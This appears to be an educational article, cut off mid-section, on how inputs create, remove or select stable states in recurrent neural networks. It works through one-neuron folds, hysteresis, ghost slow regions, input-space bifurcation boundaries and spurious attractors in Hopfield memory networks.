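# Stable states in trained neural networks and how inputs change them

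## States, attractors and the three things an input can do

A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, called its *state*, and at each step combines it with a new input to produce the state for the next step. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural architectures, defines state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without the full past history. A feedforward image classifier has no state in this sense, so it gives a picture the same label whatever it processed a minute ago. A recurrent network can respond differently to the same input because its state can differ.

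This makes a recurrent network a dynamical system, meaning a system whose next state follows by a rule from its present one. Such systems tend to settle into rest, a repeating cycle, or irregular motion that continues indefinitely within a bounded region. These settled behaviours are called attractors, and a network that holds a memory or keeps to a decision usually relies on them.

### The update rule

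For a network whose training is over, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, write the rule as

$$x[k+1] = G(u[k+1],\, x[k]),$$

where $k$ counts the steps, $x$ is the state and $u$ the input. In their model $G$ has the form

$$G(u,x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\phi\big(W_r x + W_{in}u + W_{fb}\,\psi(x)\big).$$

The matrix $W_r$ holds the network's connections to itself, $W_{in}$ brings in the input, and $W_{fb}$ feeds the output $\psi(x)$ back. The function $\phi$ is a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far the state moves in one step. Training adjusts the matrices. After training, the matrices and $G$ are fixed, and only the state and the input can vary.

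Much of the theory uses continuous time instead, with a velocity in place of a jump. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the standard equation in a form equivalent to

$$\tau\,\dot{y} = -y + \psi(Wy + \theta + I),$$

with state $y$, time constants $\tau$, weights $W$, biases $\theta$ and input $I$. The term $-y$ pulls the activity towards zero, and the feedback and the input push against it.

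### Where the state settles

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn on an equation much simpler than any network:

$$\dot{x} = x - x^3 + u.$$

A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Here that means the velocity is zero, which happens at −1, 0 and 1 when the input $u$ is zero. The sign of the derivative of the right-hand side, $1-3x^2$, determines whether each point is stable. At −1 and 1 the derivative is −2, so a small displacement shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ and both points are stable. At 0 it is +1, so a small displacement grows and the point is unstable.

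With many variables, the derivative becomes the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of every component of the rule with respect to every component of the state. Its eigenvalues are the growth rates of small displacements. In continuous time, a fixed point is stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. In discrete time, an eigenvalue multiplies the displacement at each step, so every eigenvalue must lie inside the unit circle (absolute value below 1). For example, the map $x \mapsto x/2 + 1$ has a fixed point at 2 and an eigenvalue of ½, so any displacement from 2 halves at every step.

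An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and stay on. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states that lead to it. In the equation above, every positive starting value leads to 1 and every negative one to −1, so zero is the boundary between two basins. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) calls a system *multistable* if at least two attractors coexist in its state space.

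In more than one dimension, the boundary usually runs through a *saddle*, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, give a two-variable example: $\dot{x}_1 = (1-x_1^2)x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$. It has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin, where the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Trajectories approach the saddle along the stable direction and leave along the unstable one, towards one attractor or the other. A saddle with hundreds of stable directions and a single unstable one can draw in trajectories from a large part of a network's state space and send each towards one of two outcomes.

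An attractor can be more than a single point. A *limit cycle* is an isolated loop that the state goes around forever. For example, the swing of a pendulum clock returns to the same size after a nudge. *Chaos* is bounded motion in which tiny differences grow. The map $x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$ keeps its values between 0 and 1, but two starting values a millionth apart typically lead to unrelated values after about twenty steps.

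The *Lyapunov exponent* measures this as the average exponential rate at which a small gap between two trajectories grows or shrinks. For that last map it is ln 2, which means the gap doubles at each step. To estimate the exponent in a network, *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) follows tiny perturbations through the Jacobians along a run, discards a warm-up period and averages over several random input sequences. A positive value means chaos. A negative value doesn't rule out other attractors, because the exponent describes only the neighbourhood of one trajectory. In the cubic equation, for example, it is −2 at both attractors, and a run that ends on one doesn't reveal the other.

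*Contraction* is a stronger property. In discrete time, it means that each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. The rule $x \mapsto x/2+1$ halves the distance each time, so after ten steps any gap is under a thousandth of its original size. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) notes that a contracting system whose rule does not change with time always has exactly one equilibrium, and that every start converges to it. The cubic equation has two attractors, so it cannot contract everywhere. It contracts only where $1-3x^2$ is negative, beyond about ±0.58.

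A *bifurcation* is a change in the number, type or stability of attractors as some quantity varies. In a *fold*, or saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable fixed point meet and disappear, or appear together, as one real eigenvalue passes through zero. In a *Hopf bifurcation*, the real parts of a pair of complex eigenvalues become positive and the fixed point loses its stability, and a limit cycle often replaces it as the attractor. The quantity that varies can be a weight or the input.

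### A brief input pushes the state

If the cubic equation starts at rest at −1 and a pulse sets $u$ to 3 for half a unit of time, the state crosses zero after about 0.36 units and continues to 1 after the pulse ends. If a pulse of the same height lasts only 0.1 units, the state reaches roughly −0.7 and then returns to −1. Once either pulse ends, the equation has the same attractors as before, and the pulse has changed only the state.

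Memory devices work this way. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-bit memory whose output should match the sign of the latest input pulse. A large enough pulse carries the state over a saddle to the other attractor, and noise can do the same. In either case, the current input no longer explains the current behaviour, because the pulse or noise that selected the attractor may be long past. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes two periods of a task that have identical inputs and therefore identical fixed points. The state ends at a different fixed point in each period because it starts from a different place.

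Removing an input can show whether it merely pushed the state. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* applies this test to two networks that represent a path to a goal. A strong perturbation switched both networks to an alternative path. The handcrafted network stayed on that path after the perturbation ended, so the path was probably already an attractor. The trained network returned to its original path, which suggests that its undisturbed dynamics had one stable fixed point and that the alternative existed only under the perturbation.

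### A constant input changes the attractors

Holding the input $u$ at a constant value can remove an attractor without changing the rule. As this value rises from zero, the stable point near −1 and the unstable point near 0 move towards each other. At $u \approx 0.385$ they meet at about −0.58 and vanish in a fold. For larger $u$, only one attractor remains, somewhat beyond 1, and the system converges to it from every starting point.

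A constant input $u_0$ can change a network's attractors because it enters the squashing function as a constant vector $W_{in}u_0$, just as a bias does. Beer observes that only the sum $I + \theta$ matters to the dynamics, and absorbs the input into the bias. A network under a new constant input is therefore mathematically a network with new biases, which can have new attractors. The input changes the effect of the weights without changing the weights themselves. Beer's Jacobian is $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\psi') - \mathbf{1}$ (with the time constants set to 1), where $\psi'$ is the slope of each neuron's squashing function at its current operating point. An input that drives a neuron into the flat part of the curve brings its slope close to zero and nearly disconnects it from the feedback loop, while an input that returns it to the steep part reconnects it.

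Input can make a network more stable or less stable. According to *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020), a static input can make a chaotic network settle on a fixed point, but it can also make a stable network chaotic if the network has a certain kind of gate.

An input can both push the state and change the attractors. The pulse of height 3 was far above the fold at 0.385, so the equation had only one attractor during the pulse. It still counts as a push because it ended before the state had settled and because the behavior of interest came afterwards. It is useful to compare how long an input stays constant with how long the state needs to settle. When inputs change in steps, Driscoll and colleagues treat each constant stretch as a separate system with its own fixed points, and the state at the end of one stretch becomes the starting state for the next.

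### A varying input drives the network

Speech, video and sensor readings never stay constant long enough for that. If $u = 0.1\sin t$ in the cubic equation, no state has zero velocity at all times, so strictly there are no fixed points. There are instead two stable motions, one oscillating near 1 and the other near −1, and nearly every starting state converges to one of them.

Ceni and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a network under a constant input $u_0$ has a stable fixed point, and nearby states get closer to it by a fixed factor at each step. Then any input sequence that stays close enough to $u_0$, however irregular, produces exactly one stable response near that point. A network with several such points has at least that many stable responses. The number of distinct stable responses to a given input sequence is called the echo index. If two copies of the network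 start in the same basin and receive the same sequence, their states converge, though neither copy comes to rest.

The Lyapunov exponent and contraction also apply in this setting, with both trajectories receiving the same input. In *A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025), contraction under a common input means that repeated presentations of one signal gradually produce the same response, whatever the starting state. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) finds that stronger input fluctuations lower the largest exponent, which favors contraction. They do this partly by keeping more neurons in the flat part of their activation curves and partly by weakening the correlation between successive Jacobians.

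A network can be unstable under a changing input even if its fixed points are all stable when the input is frozen at each value it takes. Consider a linear system with two variables whose input switches it between two rules. The first rule replaces $(a, b)$ with $(2b, 0)$, and the second replaces it with $(0, 2a)$. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and either rule on its own sends every state to zero within two steps. But if the rules alternate, starting with the second, the state $(1, 0)$ grows fourfold every two steps. Eigenvalues describe what happens when the same rule is applied repeatedly. When the rule keeps changing, it is much safer to bound how much each step can stretch the distance between two states, which is why contraction matters so much for driven networks.

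The frozen picture also leaves out how fast the input changes. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) distinguishes a critical level of input, at which a stable state disappears, from a critical rate, above which the system fails to keep up with a stable state that still exists. Take $\dot{x} = (x+\lambda)^2 - 1$. For every fixed $\lambda$ there is a stable point at $-\lambda-1$ and an unstable one at $-\lambda+1$. If $\lambda$ grows at a steady rate $r$, the distance $y = x+\lambda$ obeys $\dot{y} = y^2 - 1 + r$, which has no fixed point when $r$ exceeds 1. The state then grows without bound, although a check at any single value of $\lambda$ would find a stable point. An earlier paper from climate science, *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), classifies sudden transitions by whether noise, a bifurcation or the rate of change causes them. These categories correspond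 fairly well to pushing, changing and driving.

### What testing leaves unseen

A test runs a trained network on a limited set of inputs and starting states, for a limited number of steps. It will miss an attractor that exists only under an untested input, one whose basin no test run entered, or one that the state reaches only after more steps than were run. When the network goes into use, it tends to receive new inputs, start from new states and run for longer, all at once, while its weights stay unchanged. An *untrained attractor* is an attractor that is present in the trained network but was absent from its training data.

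Göring and colleagues study models that learn a dynamical system from recordings of it. They prove that general-purpose methods without suitable built-in structure cannot, in general, learn what happens in basins they have no data from, and that the error from a missed attractor grows in proportion to the volume of its basin. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) reports an exception in reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections and a trained linear readout. After training on trajectories from just one basin, they correctly predicted behaviour in others. This requires the trajectories to carry enough information about the whole system, which is hard for a developer to check without already knowing the other basins.

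*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that recurrent models fail on long sequences because training exposed them to only some of the states they can reach, and a long run eventually takes them outside those states. A hundred extra training steps from more varied starting states were enough for Mamba-2, a family of recurrent language models, to handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. Because the extra training changed the starting states and not what the models read, this is decent evidence that unfamiliar states caused the failures.

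A good score does not rule out hidden attractors either. Versteeg and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce recorded brain activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics, and that models with invented features often score better than models without them.

Contraction would close much of this gap. If a network contracts over its whole state space under every input it can receive, the effect of its starting state fades and it cannot have a second attractor. But such a network cannot hold a memory indefinitely, which many tasks require. Ceni and colleagues give the example of adding a stream of numbers modulo $N$. The correct running total depends on the number the network started with, so the network needs $N$ different responses to the same stream. They add that for a task with only one right response, a second stable response may be a sign that training went wrong.

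## One to three neurons: calculating when an input creates a stable state

The smallest network that can hold two stable states is a single neuron that feeds its output back to itself. Its update rule is

$$x \mapsto \tanh(ax + b + s),$$

where $a$ is the weight of the connection to itself, $b$ is the bias and $s$ is the contribution of a constant input, which simply adds to the bias. For this neuron, a short calculation gives the inputs at which a second stable state appears.

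### The fold in one neuron

A fixed point satisfies $x = \tanh(ax + c)$, where $c = b + s$ is the total bias. No simple formula gives $x$ in terms of $c$, but the reverse is easy:

$$c = \operatorname{artanh}(x) - ax.$$

Every $x$ between −1 and 1 is therefore a fixed point for exactly one total bias. The number of fixed points at a given bias is the number of times this curve takes that value.

If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the curve only rises, so the neuron has a single fixed point whatever the input. If $a$ is greater than 1, the curve rises, falls and rises again, and some biases have three fixed points. The curve turns where its derivative, $1/(1-x^2) - a$, is zero, which means

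$$a(1-x^2) = 1.$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the update rule at the fixed point, and so it is the neuron's only eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 1 marks a fold in discrete time. The folds therefore lie at

$$x = \pm\sqrt{1 - 1/a}, \qquad |c| = \sqrt{a(a-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-1/a}.$$

For $a = 2$ this gives $x = \pm 0.707$ and $|c| = 0.533$. Two stable states, with an unstable one between them, exist only while $|b+s|$ is below about 0.533. This range of $b+s$ depends strongly on the weight $a$. It is ±1.30 at $a = 3$ but ±0.0007 at $a = 1.01$, which is so narrow that a randomly varying input keeps leaving it.

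With $a = 2$ and a bias of −0.8, the neuron has these fixed points:

| Input $s$ | Total bias | Stable states | Unstable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.99 | none |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.98 and 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.96 and 0.96 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.99 | none |

*The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics* (Rehmer and Kroll, 2022) maps the same neuron over a grid of weights and biases. Rehmer and Kroll leave out the input because they say it does not affect the location or stability of the fixed points. That is wrong for an input that stays on, because it shifts the bias by $s$. Their map is still useful if one reads its bias axis as $b + s$.

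The map also covers negative weights. When the weight is below −1, the neuron can flip between two values at every step. With $a = -2$ and no total bias, for example, it alternates between 0.96 and −0.96. A strong enough input stops the flipping by raising the eigenvalue at the fixed point to −1. For this weight, the same calculation gives a threshold at a total bias of about ±2.30.

### Hysteresis and the state that a test misses

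Suppose the input $s$ to the neuron with $a = 2$ and $b = -0.8$ rises slowly from zero. The state stays low until $s$ reaches about 1.33, where the low state meets the unstable one and both vanish. The neuron then jumps from −0.71 to 0.99. If the input then falls slowly, the neuron stays high until $s$ is about 0.27 and drops from 0.71 to −0.99. For any input between 0.27 and 1.33, the output therefore depends on the input's history as well as its present value. This is called *hysteresis*.

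A test at $s = 0.4$ can easily miss the high state at 0.87, which the neuron reaches only from starting values above 0.43. If the neuron starts at zero, it moves to −0.38, −0.82 and −0.97 and settles at −0.98. A neuron that has already settled without input starts at −0.99, even farther from the values that lead to the high state. Repeating the test from the same start gives the same result, so it adds no evidence about the high state.

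Varying the starting value would help here, since about 28% of the values between −1 and 1 lie in the high basin. Lowering the input from 1.4 to 0.4, as well as raising it from zero, would also help. In a large network, the basin of an unknown attractor may be a far smaller share of the state space, so random starts could easily miss it.

During use, a change in the input can move the neuron into its high state. If the input rises to 1.4 for long enough and then returns to 0.4, the neuron settles at 0.87, even though it settled at −0.98 in every test that started from rest with the input at 0.4.

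### The slow region that a vanished pair leaves behind

If the neuron starts from its low state at $s = 0.4$ and the input jumps to 1.4, the higher input must last at least thirteen steps for the neuron to stay high once the input returns to 0.4. After twelve steps the neuron has reached only 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.43, so it falls back to the low state. After thirteen steps it has reached 0.76, which is above the threshold.

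The state spends most of those steps near −0.71, where the low state and the unstable state met and vanished. At $s = 1.4$ no fixed point exists there, but the update rule still maps that value nearly to itself, so the state moves by only about 0.03 per step. Such a slow region is called a *ghost*.

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, give a definition that applies to networks of any size. At a ghost, the speed of the state has a local minimum that is not zero, and all directions except the direction of travel are stable. Nearby trajectories therefore funnel into a single slow channel. Motion along it follows, in suitable units,

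$$\dot\kappa = r + \kappa^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the position along the channel and $r$ measures how far the system is past the fold. For negative $r$ the equation has two fixed points, and for positive $r$ it has none. In the second case a trajectory that starts at $\kappa = 0$ follows $\sqrt{r}\tan(\sqrt{r}\,t)$ and escapes after a time $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. The delay grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero.

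In the neuron with $a = 2$, the whole passage takes roughly $3.7/\sqrt{d}$ steps, where $d$ is how far the input is beyond the fold. The formula gives about 14 steps at $s = 1.4$, close to the number the neuron takes, and about 370 steps at $d = 0.0001$. In the second case, a 100-step test would seem to show a stable state near −0.71 that doesn't exist, so short tests can produce false positives as well as miss real attractors.

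A network can use a ghost as a timer because its state passes through the ghost slowly. Dinc and colleagues find that ghosts appear in recurrent networks trained on working-memory tasks just before performance suddenly improves. A delay of length $T$ requires an $r$ proportional to $1/T^2$, so long delays need very precise weights. For a simple model of a ghost that stores a delay, *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) derives a usable learning rate proportional to $1/T^4$, so doubling the delay makes that rate sixteen times smaller.

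### Boundaries in the space of inputs

With two or three neurons, each with its own input, the folds are no longer two points on a line. They become curves or surfaces that divide the space of possible inputs into regions with different behaviour. Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, derive formulas for these boundaries in the discrete-time network

$$x \mapsto \tanh(Wx + u),$$

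with fixed weights $W$ and constant inputs $u$. A fixed point can change its stability only when an eigenvalue of its Jacobian reaches the unit circle, which can happen in three ways:

| Boundary | Eigenvalue on the boundary | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | +1 | Two fixed points appear or vanish together |
| Period doubling | −1 | The state can start to alternate between two values |
| Neimark–Sacker | A complex pair of absolute value 1 | A fixed point loses its stability and an oscillation can arise |

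The Neimark–Sacker boundary is the discrete-time counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation.

Solving each eigenvalue condition and the fixed-point equation together for the inputs is awkward, so Haschke and Steil solve them separately. At a fixed point, the slope of each neuron's tanh is $\psi_i = 1 - x_i^2$, and the Jacobian $J$ is the weight matrix with each row multiplied by the corresponding slope. The eigenvalue condition therefore becomes an equation in the slopes alone. For example, a fold requires $\det(J - \mathbf{1}) = 0$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. With three neurons, this equation is linear in each slope, so any two slopes determine the third.

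The remaining step turns slopes into states and states into inputs:

$$x_i = \pm\sqrt{1 - \psi_i}, \qquad u = \operatorname{artanh}(x) - Wx.$$

With one neuron, the procedure reduces to the earlier calculation. The fold condition is $a\psi = 1$, the two signs give $x = \pm\sqrt{1-1/a}$, and the last formula gives the two critical biases.

For a case with two neurons, take the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -1.1 \\ 1.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

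which form part of an example in the same paper. Without input, zero is a fixed point and both slopes there are 1. The eigenvalues are $0.7 \pm 1.1i$, with absolute value 1.30, so the state spirals away from zero and ends up in an oscillation. An input can stop this by pushing the neurons towards the flat parts of their curves. The determinant of $W$ is 1.7, so the Neimark–Sacker boundary lies where $1.7\,\psi_1\psi_2 = 1$.

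One solution has both slopes equal to 0.767, so both states are 0.483 in absolute value. If both states are positive, the inputs are $u_1 = 0.72$ and $u_2 = -0.34$. The other choices of sign give three more points. All four points are equally far from the origin, a quarter turn apart, and lie on a nearly circular boundary. The network oscillates for inputs inside this boundary and comes to rest for inputs outside it.

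Haschke, Steil and Ritter (2001) had already derived such a boundary for two neurons in *Controlling oscillatory behaviour of a two neuron recurrent neural network using inputs*, and used the inputs to adjust the oscillation frequency inside it. How much the inputs can change the frequency depends on the weights. With the weights above, small oscillations at the boundary take about 6.3 to 6.4 steps per cycle wherever the input crosses it, so the choice of input has little effect on the frequency near the boundary.

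### An oscillator that the inputs control

Haschke and Steil then let this pair of neurons drive a third neuron, which has no connections back to the pair. The third neuron's self-connection has a weight above 1, so it can have two stable states, like the single neuron above. Inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ determine whether the pair oscillates and how fast, while $u_3$ determines how strongly the third neuron follows the pair.

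The third neuron's output swings most when its total input averages zero, because its tanh is steepest there. As $u_3$ moves the average away from zero, the neuron spends more time on a flat part of the curve and the swing shrinks smoothly towards zero. The inputs control both the frequency and the amplitude, within limits set by the weights.

The third neuron still shows hysteresis while it oscillates. As $u_3$ rises and then falls, the neuron switches between two stable oscillations, at a different input value in each direction. For some values of $u_3$, the same weights and inputs therefore support both oscillations, and the neuron's history determines which one appears. With a stronger connection from the pair, the drive carries the neuron across both folds in every cycle. The two oscillations are then replaced by a nearly rectangular wave that jumps between the high and low branches.

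This example clearly shows that inputs alone can determine whether a network has a resting state, an oscillation or coexisting oscillations, but that clarity depends largely on the one-way design. Because the third neuron sends no signal back to the other two, the boundary conditions split into those for the pair and those for the single neuron, and one can predict most of the behaviour without calculating the full three-dimensional diagram.

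### The same fold in continuous time

In continuous time, a neuron moves gradually towards the value that its input and feedback dictate. Beer and Daniels (2010), in *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks*, give the condition for any S-shaped activation function. A neuron can have two stable states only if its self-weight $w$ exceeds 1 divided by the steepest slope of that function. The logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, has a steepest slope of ¼, so $w$ must exceed 4. The two stable states then coexist while the net input lies within a distance $h$ of $-w/2$, where

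$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{w(w-4)} - \operatorname{arcosh}\left(\tfrac{w}{2} - 1\right).$$

For $w = 6$, the left and right edges of this range are about −3.42 and −2.58. Below the left edge the neuron always ends up off, and above the right edge it always ends up on. Between the edges, the outcome depends on the neuron's earlier state. A tanh neuron with $a = 2$ corresponds to a logistic neuron with $w = 8$, and converting the edges from this formula back to tanh units gives the same ±0.533 as before.

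Each neuron in a network gets part of its net input from the others. Logistic outputs stay between 0 and 1, so the weights limit how much that part can vary. Suppose a neuron with $w = 6$ receives one connection of weight 1 from another neuron. If its bias plus any outside input is below −4.42, it ends up off regardless of the other neuron's output. If that sum is above −2.58, it always ends up on. In either case it contributes only a constant, and the network behaves in the long run like one with fewer neurons.

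*Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ashwin and Postlethwaite, 2020) uses this fold as a building block. In its two-neuron network, the first neuron outputs almost exactly 1 when active, so the weight connecting it to the second neuron acts like a constant input of the same size. Ashwin and Postlethwaite approximate the weight at the fold as 0.3027. The formula from Beer and Daniels, applied to the second neuron alone, gives 0.3029.

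A ring of three such neurons has its fold at almost the same place, at a weight of 0.30287 in a numerical calculation. For smaller weights the ring has three stable states, each with one neuron active, and it stays in one of them until noise or an input moves it to another. At a weight of 0.305 all three have vanished. The ring then cycles without any input, pausing at the ghost of each former state, and the pauses grow without limit as the weight falls towards the fold. Since the weight acts like an input, giving every neuron a constant input of 0.005 at a weight of 0.300 should have nearly the same effect, making the ring cycle instead of holding a state.

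### Why the formulas stop at small networks

The back-transformation from slopes to inputs also makes the complete diagram hard to calculate for larger networks. Each slope belongs to two possible states, one positive and one negative, so every boundary in the space of slopes splits into as many as $2^n$ branches in the space of inputs for $n$ neurons, which is 8 for three neurons and about a million for twenty. Haschke and Steil conclude that calculating and plotting the complete diagram is not feasible beyond three neurons. For the same reason, Haschke's *Bifurcations in discrete-time neural networks* (2003) examines only selected slices and one-way networks when there are more than two neurons.

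When a large network has only a few inputs, its diagram is a low-dimensional slice that can be drawn, but the boundaries are still hard to calculate because they depend on the states of all the neurons. Checking the stability of one known fixed point requires only one set of eigenvalues, which takes much less computation than showing that no other fixed points exist. Networks of ReLU units allow a different approach because their activation function consists of two straight pieces, and each combination of pieces gives a linear equation.

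Brute-force search becomes impractical almost as quickly. For two neurons with four weights and two biases, Rehmer and Kroll tested 17 values of each parameter, or about 24 million settings. The same grid for three neurons would need nearly 600 trillion. For continuous-time networks, Beer's earlier work gave exact expressions for folds and Hopf bifurcations in networks of any size, but using them to describe all possible networks took a lot of computation. Beer and Daniels report that calculating the probability that all neurons in a four-neuron network are saturated took more than 250 million four-dimensional integrals. They reduced the work to one-dimensional integrals, but the result is an average over random networks and doesn't give the attractors of any particular one.

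Even a complete set of these boundaries would miss some changes, because Haschke and Steil consider only bifurcations of fixed points. Oscillations can also split, merge or vanish, even while every fixed point keeps its stability, and no general formula covers those changes.

For larger networks, researchers locate folds numerically, usually along a few chosen directions. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) computes a fold surface for 81 neurons by varying only three of the 3,240 weights. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) varies one sensory input to a trained network and finds four folds between −0.015 and 0.020. Two of the folds each create a pair of fixed points, and the other two each remove a pair. Testing inputs at intervals of 0.05 could miss all four folds.

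A common numerical method, *continuation*, starts from a known fixed point and follows it as the input changes, including through folds and along unstable stretches. In the single neuron, it would find the state that testing from rest missed, because all the neuron's fixed points lie on one connected curve. The curve runs from the low state up to the fold at $s = 1.33$, back along the unstable state to the fold at 0.27, and then onto the high state. In a larger network, the fixed points may lie on several separate curves, and continuation along one curve will not find the others.

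## A memory network whose stored patterns compete with the input

The boundary formulas become unmanageable beyond a few neurons. For one family of networks, however, an *energy function* limits the possible kinds of attractor in a network of any size. The physicist John Hopfield introduced these networks in 1982 as a model of memory. Their weights make each stored pattern an attractor, so a network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern can settle on the original.

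### Why the network settles

In the two-state version, each of the $N$ neurons has the state $s_i = +1$ or $-1$. (Hopfield's 1982 paper used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the formulas simpler.) Connections are symmetric ($J_{ij} = J_{ji}$), so any two neurons affect each other equally strongly, and no neuron connects to itself. The neurons update one at a time, each taking the sign of the total signal it receives:

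$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}s_j + u_i, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(h_i),$$

where $u_i$ is a constant input to neuron $i$. The energy of a state is

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}s_i s_j - \sum_i u_i s_i.$$

Because the weights are symmetric, the energy terms that contain $s_i$ add up to $-s_i h_i$. An update gives $s_i$ the same sign as $h_i$, which minimizes this sum. If the neuron flips, the energy falls by $2|h_i|$, and otherwise it stays the same. The network has only $2^N$ states, so the energy cannot keep falling and the network must eventually stop changing.

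In the textbook chapter *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) points out that this proof needs both symmetric weights and one-at-a-time updates. For example, two neurons joined by a positive weight never settle if they start with opposite signs and update simultaneously, because each takes the other's sign at every step. The proof also doesn't show where the network comes to rest, which may be at a minimum that matches no memory.

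### Storing two patterns and recalling one

To store $P$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^P$, each a list of +1s and −1s, the *Hebbian rule* sets

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu.$$

Two neurons that agree in most of the patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, show that without input the energy then becomes, up to a constant,

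$$E = -\frac{N}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2, \qquad m_\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i.$$

The overlap $m_\mu$ is 1 when the state equals pattern $\mu$ and close to 0 when the two are unrelated, so states that resemble a stored pattern have low energy.

A network of eight neurons stores the patterns A = (+ + + + + + + +) and B = (+ + + + − − − −). The rule gives a weight of ¼ between any two neurons in the same half and 0 between neurons in different halves. If the network starts from A with the first neuron flipped, the other three neurons in its half give it a total input of ¾, so it flips back and the network recalls A. The energy falls from −1.5 to −3.

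If the first two neurons are both wrong, the outcome depends on which neuron updates first. A wrong neuron receives +¼ and becomes correct, but a correct neuron in the same half receives −¼ and becomes wrong. The cue is equally far from A and the reverse of B, and the network can end on either.

Larger networks can tolerate much more damage to the cue. In a simulation by Dehghani, a network of 400 neurons storing 18 random patterns perfectly recalled a pattern from a cue with 28% of its neurons flipped.

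### Attractors that nobody stored

The eight-neuron network stores only two patterns, A and B, but it has four attractors, which are A, B and their reverses. Reversing a state changes the sign of every overlap but not its square, so a state and its reverse have the same energy.

With three or more stored patterns, mixtures also appear. In a mixture of three, each neuron takes the majority sign of the three patterns at that position. For random patterns in a large network, this state has an overlap of ½ with each of the three. The signal to each neuron has magnitude 1.5 where all three patterns agree and 0.5 elsewhere, and it always matches the neuron's current sign. The mixture is therefore stable, although its energy is higher than a stored pattern's, at about $-3N/8$ rather than $-N/2$.

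Yampolskaya and Mehta describe mixtures of an odd number of patterns as the most common of these *spurious* attractors. Each pattern can enter a mixture either as stored or reversed, so ten stored patterns allow 960 mixtures of three, compared with 20 single patterns when reversed ones are counted. Spurious states are an early example of untrained attractors, which also appear in reservoir computers.

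Storing too many patterns destroys the memories. With random patterns, the interference at each neuron has a variance of about $P/N$, against a signal of 1. By this estimate, only about 0.4% of the neurons in a stored pattern would be unstable at $P = 0.138N$. But each wrong neuron adds interference, which can flip others. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky accounted for this feedback and found that recall breaks down at about $0.138N$ patterns. Above this limit, the energy still has many minima, but they no longer correspond reliably to the stored patterns.

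### A constant input tilts the landscape

A constant input adds the term $-\sum_i u_i s_i$ to the energy, which lowers the energy of states that resemble the input and raises that of their opposites. The network still settles, but possibly at different minima.

Suppose the eight-neuron network receives an input shaped like pattern A, with strength $c$. Below $c = 0.75$, all four attractors remain. Above 0.75, the input outweighs the largest signal that any neuron can receive from the others, and A is the only attractor left.

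An input that matches no memory is more troublesome. With the alternating input $c\,(+ - + - + - + -)$, the attractors are:

| Strength $c$ | Attractors |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | A, B and their reverses |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | The same four, the alternating pattern, and four states with one alternating half and one uniform half |
| Above 0.75 | The alternating pattern only |

In the middle range, the stored patterns are still stable, so tests that start from them would show no problem and would miss five attractors. If the strength rises above 0.75 for long enough and then returns to zero, the network loses its earlier memory. It moves from the alternating pattern to A, B or one of their reverses, depending on the order of the updates.

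A memory network can also be designed to use a constant input for recall. In *Dynamic Organization of Hierarchical Memories* (2016), an attractor that matches the target emerges when the network receives the learned input at the strength used in training.

### Starting state, brief clamp or change of weights

In the classical account, the cue is the network's starting state, so it selects a basin without changing the landscape. In *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks*, Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024) object that this account doesn't explain how an outside signal becomes the starting state of a network that is already active.

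One answer is to apply the signal as a temporary clamp. In the continuous-time version, $\dot x = -x + W\Psi(x) + u$, the input $u$ acts for a short time and then stops. Like the pulses in the first section, it changes only the network's state.

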